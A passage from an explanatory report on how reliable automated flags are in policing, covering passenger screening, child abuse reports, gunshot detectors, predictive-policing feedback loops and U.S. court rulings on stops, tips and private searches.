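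This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to hash matching. The hash of an innocent photo hardly ever matches one on the list of known abuse images, and possessing such an image is itself a crime, so the software doesn't have to infer an intention from words, as software that predicts violence does.

### Air passengers

Few organizations publish what happens to their flags at each stage. The European Union's system for screening air passengers is an exception. Airlines send their booking records to a police unit in each country, where software compares them with police databases and with patterns that officials associate with crime, such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveler would choose. Staff must check every match before they pass it on.

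In 2019 the software flagged 590 of every 100,000 passengers, and staff passed on 110, according to the European Commission (2020). In 2018 the software flagged 250 of every 100,000, and staff passed on 40.

The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on these numbers in 2022, when it ruled on a challenge to the system. It concluded that in each year at least five out of six people flagged were false matches. That fits 2018, when staff discarded 84 percent of the matches, but slightly overstates the share for 2019, when they discarded 81 percent. The Court still upheld the system, largely because staff check the results, a safeguard that a later section discusses.

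When staff discard a match, it is fairly clear that the system made an error, such as flagging a passenger who shares a name with a wanted person. A match that staff pass on may still be wrong, so these figures are an upper limit on the system's precision.

Germany has published what happened next. Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions in parliament, covers about 177 million passengers, counting frequent fliers more than once:

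- The software produced 247,042 cases.
- Staff confirmed 100,406 of them, or 41 percent.
- Officers found the person they were looking for, and took some action, 12,819 times.
- Of those actions, 1,556 rested on an arrest notice.

Only about 5 percent of the original cases thus led officers to the right person, but the other 95 percent were not necessarily false. More than 76,000 of the forwarded matches concerned wanted objects, and the government has not evaluated their outcomes. Some passengers also never boarded the flights they had booked. An arrest is not always the aim either, because many notices call only for observing or questioning someone.

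The German data do not show whether suspicious travel patterns reliably indicate crime. Patterns produced only 4,615 of the cases, databases produced the rest, and the government did not say how many of the pattern cases its staff confirmed. That figure would be the most useful one for judging flags like the one on Anna Hale's car, which also came from a travel pattern.

### Reports of child abuse material

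Germany also counts how many of NCMEC's reports its police can use. In 2024, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports, and its staff judged 106,353 of them, or 52 percent, to be relevant under German criminal law. These figures come from a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The number of relevant reports was up from 89,336 in 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

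The 48 percent may include accurate reports of things that break American law or a company's rules but are legal in Germany. It therefore does not measure how many reports were false, in the sense of accusing someone of something that did not happen. Even a report that is relevant under criminal law may still name the wrong person, such as the owner of a hacked account.

Other reports describe a real crime that police cannot pursue. In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, says that 75 percent of leads identify a suspect. He expects 95 percent if internet providers have to keep records for three months of who used which IP address. If he is right, most failures to identify a suspect come from deleted records, not inaccurate flags. Amazon's 1.1 million reports about its training data also failed for a reason unrelated to accuracy, because they had no user behind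 them.

Münch also said that the BKA had forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. That is far fewer than the 106,353 relevant reports and hard to reconcile with an identification rate of 75 percent, unless the BKA combined many reports into one case or calculated the rate from a smaller group. The three figures probably count different things, so dividing one by another would not give a reliable error rate.

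In 2026 New Mexico took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to trial over its protection of children. An investigator from the state's task force on internet crimes against children testified that many of the company's tips were "junk". Meta replied that it has supported the prosecution of offenders for years, and pointed to praise from the Justice Department and NCMEC for its cooperation and reports.

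Both accounts may be true. A company can answer quickly when detectives ask for help and still send them many useless reports. The investigator's testimony deserves some weight because he handles such tips for a living, but it is an impression without a count, and the state called him to support its case. "Junk" is also ambiguous. A detective might use the word for an innocent family photo or for a real abuse image that arrives without enough information to trace anyone. Both waste his time, but only the first puts an innocent person under suspicion.

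The law makes junk likely, because a company risks a fine for failing to report and generally pays nothing for a useless report.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

The best-known dispute about wrong alerts concerns ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to detect gunfire. Software picks out possible gunshots and estimates their location. A company employee then listens to the recording and sends police an alert if the employee thinks the sound was gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts to which the city sent officers between January 2020 and May 2021.

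Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 alerts, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. For most of the others, officers used a catch-all code for miscellaneous police service. The inspector general could match only 1,056 alerts to a report of a stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts and patted down at least one person in 825 cases, but they recovered a gun in only 152.

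The company said that its system was 97 percent accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). This figure differs widely from the inspector general's because the company and the inspector general handled unexplained alerts in opposite ways. The inspector general counted the alerts that led to evidence of a crime. The company relied largely on police departments to report mistakes, so it counted an alert as correct if officers found nothing and did not complain.

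The system's true precision lies somewhere between 9 and 97 percent, and the records do not allow a better estimate. Many of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real shots, since a gunman can drive away before police arrive and cartridge cases are easy to miss in the dark. Others were presumably fireworks. Inspector General Joseph Ferguson's office concluded that alerts "rarely produce documented evidence of a gun-related crime", but he did not call the unconfirmed ones false. His office blamed poor record-keeping for part of the uncertainty.

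Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson declined to renew the contract. The 2021 figures describe software that is now several years old. They are still useful because human review did not solve the problem, even though an employee had listened to and approved all 50,176 of those alerts.

### The cases that nobody flags

Misses are harder to count than false flags because police look into at least some of the people whom software flags, but nobody looks into those it passes over.

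Meta took action against 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97 percent of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). The percentage covers only content that Meta eventually acted on, so the remaining 3 percent is not the miss rate. If the company found 97 images itself, users reported three more and another thousand went unnoticed, the figure would still be 97 percent.

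Outsiders find some of what companies miss. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reports that Meta ran more than 300 paid ads containing such imagery in 2026. Most showed an AI-altered photo of a child. The ads reached more than 29,000 people. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that Meta had removed about half of them by September 1 and took down the rest after learning of them. Altered photos are easy to miss because a newly made image has no match on a list of known files.

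Three hundred ads prove that Meta's systems miss things, but not how often. A company can also send many reports without catching most offenders. Jurors in the New Mexico trial heard that Meta had sent an overwhelming number of tips while groomers could still reach children on its platform, according to the legal news service MLex.

A company could estimate its miss rate by having people read a random sample of unflagged accounts. This is easy and harmless for public posts. For private conversations, it means reading the messages of people nobody suspects, and it would hardly work for a crime as rare as planned violence. In the example above, reviewers would have to read about ten million unflagged accounts to expect to find one planner. The company could instead check whether known attackers had been flagged. The Tumbler Ridge account came to light this way, but this method finds only the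 misses that end in an attack.

### How police records shape the next flags

Misses also distort the data engineers use to build the next system. Police records list the crimes police learned of, and which crimes they learned of depends partly on where they looked. A model trained on those records will send officers back to the same places, where they will find more crime and create more records.

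Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the effect in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm concentrated on a few mostly poor and non-white neighborhoods where police had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its estimates of the likelihood of crime in those neighborhoods rose further.

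This was a simulation, and drug use suits the argument unusually well. Police learn of it mostly by looking for it, whereas the victim of a burglary usually calls them. Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues examined that difference in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), using a mathematical model that works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with ten red balls for one neighborhood and ten blue balls for another.
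2. Each day police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the neighborhood of that color.
3. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11 days out of 100 in the red neighborhood and on 10 out of 100 in the blue one. Splitting patrols in proportion to crime would give the red neighborhood 52 percent of them. In the model, its share eventually approaches 100 percent, because it gains balls from both slightly more crime and more visits. If the crime rates are equal, the shares depend on luck in the early draws.

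Crime reports from residents weaken the effect but do not remove it. A proposed remedy is to give a discovery less weight the more likely police were to be in that place. This works in the model, but to use it, a police department would have to record where every patrol went and why, including those that found nothing.

Some Chicago officers did something similar informally, citing the general frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as a reason for what they did. The inspector general's staff found this in ten of a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number. In one, an officer approached a car parked too far from the curb in an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications". He patted down a passenger, partly because of the area's reputation, and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

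The sample is small, and the officers usually gave other reasons too. But a street can get this kind of reputation only if it has microphones, which the city had installed in 12 of its 22 police districts. Most of the alerts that contributed to the reputation had also produced no evidence of a gun crime. The next section covers how courts have ruled on what such alerts can justify.

Travel-pattern flags could create the same loop. If an agency improves its software by studying the stops in which officers found drugs, it will learn mostly about routes the software already flagged. Officers would need to search some cars at random to find out whether other routes carry as many drugs, and the Fourth Amendment generally forbids such searches.

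### Evidence that flags help

Some flags have led police to dangerous people. The European Commission describes a case in which police arrested a man on arrival because his booking had matched a notice. He was wanted over the kidnapping and attempted murder of a 17-year-old, and the navigation system in his car, which was in the airport parking lot, led investigators to the victim's body. In another case, booking data showed that three children were flying out of Europe alone. Police at their destination checked the man waiting for them and found he was a convicted sex offender.

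National authorities chose these cases to show that the system works, so the cases are not evidence of how often it does. The German count is better evidence because it covers a whole year. Federal police made 982 arrests of arriving passengers in 2025 as a result of passenger data, although border officers might have caught some of those people at passport control without it. The BKA's 16,000 forwarded cases suggest that reports of abuse material help on a larger scale, but there is no figure for how many children police protected as a result.

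Researchers have tested gunshot detectors more rigorously. The Chicago inspector general cites a 2020 study of St. Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent after microphones were installed, but crime did not fall significantly. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. The microphones usually cover only part of a county, so that study could have missed a local benefit.

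In research from Washington, DC, only 12.4 percent of the gunfire incidents counted from ShotSpotter's own alerts led to an emergency call. Supporters often cite this research in reply, as evidence that detectors catch shootings nobody reports. But fireworks may have set off some of those alerts, and residents had no reason to call about fireworks.

There seems to be no comparable evidence for chatbot referrals in either direction. Successes would be hard to count even with full access to the files. If a man planning an attack gives up the idea after officers visit him, they will probably record that they found no weapon and made no arrest, just as they would if he had been joking.

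## When a flag can justify a stop, search or arrest

A flag that is more likely wrong than right can still justify a police stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court repeated that reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than 51 percent accuracy, but it has never said how much less. Judges instead ask what reason the officer had to believe the information. The Supreme Court developed the rules for answering that question in cases about tips sent by letter or phone and about a drug-detection dog, and lower courts now apply them to alerts from microphones and cameras.

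### How courts weigh a tip

On May 3, 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an unsigned letter accusing a local couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of selling drugs for a living. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida that day and leave the car there to be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it home. A detective learned that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents watched him arrive, go to a motel room in Sue's name, and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a search warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

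Before *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), many courts required prosecutors to show both how an informant knew about a crime and why police should trust him. The Supreme Court replaced this with a "totality of the circumstances" test, in which a judge considers everything together and asks whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence in a particular place. Strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. In *Gates*, an anonymous letter accusing a couple of selling drugs would not have been enough alone, because it gave no reason to believe the writer. The warrant was valid because police had confirmed travel plans that few people outside the couple's circle would have known.

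The Court applied the same approach to a street stop in *Alabama v. White* (1990). An anonymous caller told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave an apartment building in a brown station wagon with a broken taillight, drive to Dobey's Motel, and have cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers saw her walk out empty-handed and get into the car. They followed her for four miles and had her stopped just short of the motel. She let them search, and they found marijuana in the case and, later, a trace of cocaine in her purse. The Court upheld the stop by six votes to three but called it a close case. It reasoned that anyone could have described the parked car, but that predicting her trip suggested inside knowledge. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, wrote that White might have worked at the motel and that the caller might have been another police officer with a hunch.

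In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young Black male in a plaid shirt was standing at a Miami bus stop with a gun. Officers found three young men at the stop, one of them in a plaid shirt. They saw nothing suspicious but frisked all three, and the one in plaid, who was 15, had a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and an accurate description of a shirt only helps police find the person the caller means. Finding the gun did not make the search lawful, because a court considers only what officers knew before the search. Ginsburg also refused to make an exception for tips about guns, though she left open whether a report of a bomb might need less support.

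In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld a stop based on a 911 call by five votes to four. The caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off a highway, and gave its plate number. About 18 minutes later, an officer saw the truck 19 miles to the south. He followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then pulled it over, and he and a colleague smelled marijuana. Justice Clarence Thomas gave three reasons to believe the caller: she claimed to have seen the event herself, she reported it promptly, and 911 callers know that police may trace them. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that anyone who saw the truck could have said where it was, so getting its location right did not show that it had run anybody off the road.

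Anna Hale's case looks more like *J.L.* than *White*. The deputy confirmed the details in the analyst's text when he found the car, but those details did not help show whether she was carrying drugs.

### What a flag most resembles

A judge who has to assess a flag will probably compare it with something that courts already know how to test.

| Source | Track record | Basis of knowledge | Accountability for a false report |
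|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous caller | Usually unknown | Often unstated | Only if police trace the call |
| Known informant | Earlier tips that police checked | Officers can ask | Possible prosecution |
| Drug dog | Controlled tests | Smell | None, but the handler testifies |
| Wanted-list hit | Errors in the list and the camera | Somebody's report of a crime | Falls on whoever made the report |
| Officer's inference from data | Hit rates, if anyone keeps them | Records and common sense | The officer testifies under oath |
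| Algorithmic flag | Measurable, but rarely public | Matches or patterns in data | None for the software |

Lawyers cannot question software under oath, just as they cannot question an anonymous caller. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *J.L.*, worried that a truly anonymous caller "can lie with impunity." He also suggested that if a caller with a recognizable voice was right two nights in a row, police might give a third call more weight. A system that has run for years could have a far longer record, good or bad. But a travel-pattern flag does not rest on anyone's claim to have seen a crime, as the tip in *Navarette* did.

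Rehnquist wrote in *Gates* that if an informant is unusually reliable in predicting certain local crimes, police may sometimes act on his word without learning how he knew. That reasoning is the best legal argument for trusting an algorithm that nobody can explain. However, an informant earns his reputation through tips that police have checked, while a vendor may count an alert as correct because no officer complained. A software update can also change the program enough that last year's record no longer shows how reliable it is.

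A chatbot company that refers a user to police is more like a citizen who gives her name, because police can identify it. It also has the user's own words. In the San Francisco rifle case, though, Anthropic withheld the messages. If police had sought a warrant based only on the company's report, the judge would have had a reason to trust the source but less chance to see whether the threat was serious. No published ruling appears to settle whether a chatbot referral alone is enough for a stop or a warrant.

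The drug dog is the most useful comparison for an AI flag, because a dog can't explain its signal either. In 2006 a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired plate. Wheetley's German shepherd, Aldo, signaled that he smelled drugs at the door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, only 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for methamphetamine. Aldo signaled at the same truck again while Harris was out on bail, and Wheetley found nothing of interest.

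In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a Florida rule that prosecutors must always produce records of how often a drug-detection dog had been wrong on patrol. Justice Elena Kagan explained that such records can understate or overstate a dog's errors. They omit drugs the dog missed, because nobody searches the car, and they may count an alert as a mistake when the dog smelled drugs that had recently been removed. She preferred controlled tests, where the testers know which cars contain drugs. A court may presume that an alert gives probable cause if a genuine organization has certified the dog or the dog has recently completed training, but the defendant must have a chance to challenge the tests.

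A company could use *Harris* to argue that poor results on the street prove little about its software. The argument has some force for gunshot detectors, since police can fire guns near the microphones and count the alerts. It is much weaker for software that looks for people planning violence, because testers cannot hide a realistic sample of future attackers among ordinary users. Independent testing is patchy even for dogs, and UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that the field appears to have no standard rules for training and testing. EPIC, a privacy group, asked the Court in *Harris* to consider the need for background research and national standards for future techniques.

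The reliability of a signal also depends on how widely the dog is used. Suppose a dog detects drugs in 90 percent of the cars that contain them and wrongly signals at 1 percent of the others. If officers use it only on suspicious cars, one in ten of which contains drugs, about 91 percent of its signals will be correct. If they walk it past every car on a highway, where one in a thousand contains drugs, the figure falls to about 8 percent, even though the dog has the same certificate. A court that applied *Harris* to software without asking how many people it had scanned could greatly overestimate how likely a flag is to be correct.

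### Wanted lists and inferences from data

A plate reader's stolen-car alert has a firmer basis than a flag based on a pattern, because someone has usually reported a theft. The camera can still misread the plate, and the list can be out of date. Officers can catch many misreads by looking at the plate themselves. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), police had held a woman at gunpoint after a camera misread one digit of her plate. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find that the officers lacked reasonable suspicion, since nobody had compared the plate with the alert.

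In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a family at gunpoint and handcuffed some of the children because the family's license plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle's plate from Montana. The case settled for $1.9 million, according to a brief by NYU School of Law (2026) in a Virginia plate-reader case. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, describes another case in which Flock's system led officers to a red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles from the crime. The officers arrested all three people in the car, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

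Recent rulings give little guidance on how reliable an alert must be to justify a stop. Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* (2025) reports that a Virginia appeals court held in October 2025 that police did not need a warrant to consult Flock's cameras. Flock Safety's *Washington Court of Appeals Upholds Automated License Plate Readers as Constitutional* reports that in *State v. Simonson*, a Washington State court refused to exclude evidence after a Flock alert helped police find a man later charged with possessing a stolen vehicle. Both courts ruled on whether using the cameras was a search, so an alert that police obtain lawfully may still be too weak to justify a stop.

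Travel-pattern software does not rely on a list, so *Glover* may be the closer precedent. A Kansas deputy ran a pickup truck's plate and learned that its owner, Charles Glover, had a revoked license. The deputy assumed that Glover was driving and stopped the truck, although he had seen no traffic violation. The Court upheld the stop 8–1. Justice Thomas called the deputy's inference common sense, but said the stop would not have been justified if the deputy had known that the owner was in his sixties and seen that the driver was a woman in her twenties.

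Kagan agreed, but only because Kansas rarely revokes a license except for serious or repeated driving offenses. If the state had merely suspended Glover's license, perhaps over unpaid parking tickets, she doubted that an officer could use common sense to predict whether he would keep driving. She also invited defendants to use statistics. If an officer rarely found an unlicensed driver in stops of this kind, that rate alone might defeat reasonable suspicion.

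Anyone can follow the reasoning in *Glover*, but a deputy who receives a travel-pattern flag may not know why the route suggests drugs. Turning back after a few hours is also legal, unlike driving on a revoked license. Still, travel records can be one fact among several. Deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock cameras to log a man's repeated trips into Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and prosecutors cited the trips as part of the grounds for searching his car, according to Cannabis Legalization News' *Flock Cameras Tracked a Driver to Michigan*. A judge can at least assess that inference, because people can understand without software why someone might buy marijuana in the next state.

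### Gunshot alerts in court

Judges have ruled most directly on ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector. At 4:40 one morning in July 2018, it reported two shots on a dead-end street in Peoria, Illinois, and then three more. A dispatcher added that cars were leaving and that a Black man had run north. Officer Travis Ellefritz arrived about five minutes later and stopped the only car he saw. Terrill Rickmon was in the passenger seat with a bullet wound in his leg. A handgun was under the seat, and his criminal record barred him from having one.

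In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a car stop that followed alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. The majority compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would amount to reasonable suspicion. It relied on the emergency call that supported the alerts, the short time between the alerts and the stop, the empty street, the danger of a shooting and the officer's experience of gunfire there. Judge Diane Wood dissented because the police had no reason to suspect the car beyond its presence on the street. The officer had admitted that he would have stopped any car there.

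The majority reasoned that police need less confirmation in an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with *J.L.* When a detector's alert is the main sign of an emergency, a false alert creates the appearance of danger and also lowers the amount of proof police need to act on it. The reasoning was not circular in Rickmon's case because police also had the phone call. A court that applied the same reasoning to an unsupported alert would come close to the gun exception that Ginsburg rejected.

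Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man police found near the site of a ShotSpotter alert in *State v. Nimmer* (2022), but the justices split on the reasoning. Three justices reasoned that police need less suspicion for a stop when the crime is more serious, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). Justice Rebecca Dallet and two colleagues emphasized in a concurrence that the alert received no special weight. Urban Milwaukee's *State Supreme Court Rules in Milwaukee ShotSpotter Case* quotes her view that an alert gives officers "only a reason to go to a particular place".

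In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Foster* that the circumstances as a whole had justified detaining Jamar Foster. Around 2 a.m. one night in September 2019, two gunshot alerts had indicated five shots near an address in Pittsburgh. Officer Nathan Powers found Foster sitting beside a woman in a car parked in the street with its headlights on, according to WITF's *PA Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (2026). Prosecutors charged Foster with drunk driving.

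The Innocence Project (2025) had argued that only proper empirical testing, which ShotSpotter had not had, could show it to be reliable enough for reasonable suspicion. Justice Christine Donohue dissented, writing that the ruling "does little if anything to aid the bench and bar" in later cases, TribLive reports. Her complaint seems fair, because a test that weighs all the circumstances together lets a court approve stop after stop without deciding how far to trust the detector. The judges in Rickmon also left that question undecided.

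### Acting on another agency's grounds

The officer who makes a stop does not need to know the reasons for it. In December 1981 an informant told police in St. Bernard, Ohio, that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in a tavern robbery, and they sent other departments a flyer saying he was wanted for investigation. Twelve days after the robbery, police in Covington, Kentucky, stopped him because of the flyer and found guns in the car. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop because officers often have to act quickly and cannot cross-examine their colleagues first.

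This is the collective-knowledge rule, and it applies only if the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion. If it did not, the stop violates the Fourth Amendment even if the officer who made it acted sensibly.

If prosecutors relied on the analyst's text to justify stopping Hale's car, they would have to show that the analyst had reasonable suspicion. The analyst knew only that software had flagged the car, so a judge would need to examine the software. Prosecutors can avoid this by relying on the lane change alone. NC Criminal Law suggests that agencies may keep tips out of court because the tips are too weak to justify a stop or because the details are sensitive.

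The rule is harder still to apply to automated alerts. In *Hensley*, the informant had spoken to a detective, who decided that she was credible. When software sends a flag straight to patrol cars, there may be no officer whose suspicion the others can share. Courts would do best to treat such a flag as unproven information, not as another officer's judgment.

### Facial recognition as an investigative lead

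Many police departments say that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of similar faces, from which an examiner may choose one. Under this rule, officers may investigate that person but need other evidence before arresting anyone.

A photo line-up is a poor way to corroborate a facial recognition match, though it is an obvious one to try. The software has searched perhaps millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's. Police then show a witness that face among five others that were not chosen for such a close resemblance. The witness may well pick the lookalike, and the detective then seems to have two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same resemblance.

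Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition match. In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store, and the software matched a still from the store's video to Williams's expired driver's license photo. A detective put that photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She chose Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him at home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking.

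Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled, agreeing to pay him $300,000 and adopt new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

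The line-up rule is the most valuable part because it deals with the step that made the old rule useless, but it binds only Detroit. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert Williams) that year after a facial recognition match and a line-up, even though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

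### Whether statistics can single out one person

Suppose a survey shows that 60 percent of the rooms in a student residence contain illegal drugs. A 60 percent chance probably exceeds the threshold for probable cause, but few judges would let police search every room. American law requires suspicion of a particular person, and scholars disagree about whether a statistical prediction can provide it.

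Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), points out that the Supreme Court designed the reasonable suspicion standard for officers who knew almost nothing about the strangers they watched. An officer who can call up a person's record, contacts and movements in seconds can easily list specific facts about nearly anyone. The standard would then protect people very little, even if every fact were true and specific to the suspect. Ferguson thinks courts may need to require more, including attention to data that suggests innocence.

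Michael Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) finds that an algorithm uses only the data its designers gave it, while the legal test depends on all the circumstances. An officer therefore has to consider facts the program lacked, such as a uniform that explains a late-night trip. Rich doubts that the rules for informants and police dogs are adequate to control such systems, and also looks to safeguards outside the courtroom.

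In *Hassle* (2015), Jane Bambauer argues that individual suspicion is not different in kind from statistical suspicion. An officer who stops a man for pacing outside a store is also relying on how often such men turn out to be robbers. Bambauer argues that the real effect of requiring individual suspicion is to limit how many innocent people police disturb, because traditional detective work is slow. Software removes that limit, so courts should directly measure the burden on innocent people as well as the chance that each suspect is guilty.

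Bambauer's account explains the student residence better than the alternatives do. Searching every room would needlessly disturb 40 percent of the residents, even if the odds for each room were good. The account also explains why Hale's flag is more troubling than Detective McFadden's hunch. The account's weakness is that a low average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. For example, a city might disturb only one innocent resident in a thousand each year, but those residents might all live on the same few streets.

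Kagan took a position between these views in *Glover*, writing that aggregate statistics cannot replace individual suspicion but can help show whether an officer's suspicion of a particular car was reasonable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the lone dissenter, feared that the majority's decision would allow stops based on "nothing more than a demographic profile". The majority denied this and said police must still suspect a particular person of a particular crime.

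Ric Simmons is more hopeful. In *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016), he argues that algorithms could be more accurate than officers and lead to fewer searches of innocent people, provided they do not rely on race and someone combines their results with facts about the individual. He also wants courts to put numbers on reasonable suspicion and probable cause, which the Supreme Court has resisted doing since *Gates*. Vendors would then know what they have to prove, but judges could apply the numbers only to systems whose precision someone had measured, and Chicago's records were too poor to measure ShotSpotter's.

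## When a company's scanning counts as a police search

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company may scan every file and message on its service without a warrant or suspicion, and police may use what it reports. Police may be unable to use the evidence, however, if the company was searching on the government's behalf or if officers looked further into a user's files than the company had. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a computer flagged but no employee opened.

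### When a company acts for the government

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that a private party had unlawfully taken from a man. No official was involved in taking them, so the government had not searched anyone. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Court applied the same reasoning to a wife who voluntarily gave police her husband's guns.

A private party becomes the government's agent if the government is responsible enough for the search. The clearest case is compulsion, as when a statute orders companies to scan. Joint action also counts, as when a detective asks a hotel clerk to look through a guest's bag. Encouragement is harder to judge. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railroads to test workers for drugs after certain safety violations. The Supreme Court still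 treated the tests as government searches, because the rules had removed the legal obstacles to testing and the government had made plain that it wanted the tests and a share of the results.

Courts have generally held that the duty to report child abuse material does not make companies government agents, because the law does not require companies to look for it. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Google told the court that it had its own strong business interest in keeping illegal content off its services.

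A company that never scans breaks no law, whereas a railroad worker who refused a test could lose his job. A defense lawyer could still argue that the government does a good deal to encourage scanning, since it fines companies that fail to report and many companies scan with a list of hashes from NCMEC, the clearinghouse Congress established. That argument would become much stronger if Congress punished companies for not scanning, even indirectly. Critics raised this objection to the EARN IT Act, a 2020 bill that would have tied companies' protection from lawsuits to a set of official best practices.

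Political pressure is less formal. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI described its looser criteria for police referrals in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Suppose an American cabinet secretary called in a chatbot company after a similar attack and urged it to report more users. A judge would probably ask whether the official wanted more searching or only more reporting, what would happen if the company refused, and whether the company would have changed its policy anyway.

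On those facts the company would probably remain a private party. A lower threshold for referrals changes what happens to conversations that its software has already scanned, and a general plea to do more is weaker pressure than the rules in *Skinner*. OpenAI also said it was working on the new criteria several months before its letter, which suggests it did not act only because of the minister. The result could change if the official threatened to block the service unless the company scanned more, or if police used their direct contacts there to ask about particular users. No American court appears to have ruled on such a case.

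### Repeating a private search

The private search doctrine lets police look at a file that a company hands over, as long as they don't go beyond the company's own search. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and found four plastic bags of white powder inside a duct-tape tube. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. Without a warrant, an agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine.

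The Supreme Court upheld both steps. Taking out the bags merely repeated what the employees had done. There was a "virtual certainty" that the package held nothing else of significance and that the agent would learn nothing he had not already been told. The chemical test went further than the employees had, but it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. Nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine, so the Court held that the test was not a search.

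The Court ruled against the government in *Walter v. United States* (1980). A company received boxes of film by mistake, read the explicit descriptions on them and held a film up to the light, but could not make out the pictures. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. Two of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the agents had gone well beyond the private search, and the *Jacobsen* majority later adopted their approach.

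Canada has no equivalent doctrine. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus station smelled marijuana, had a locker opened, found the drug in a bag and locked it up again. Police then took the bag without a warrant. Canada's Supreme Court held that the guards were not state agents, because they would have looked in the locker without any police involvement. But it held that the man who rented the locker still had a right to privacy against the police, and it restored his acquittal. American judges would probably have upheld the police search because it only repeated the guards' search.

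### Files that nobody at the company opened

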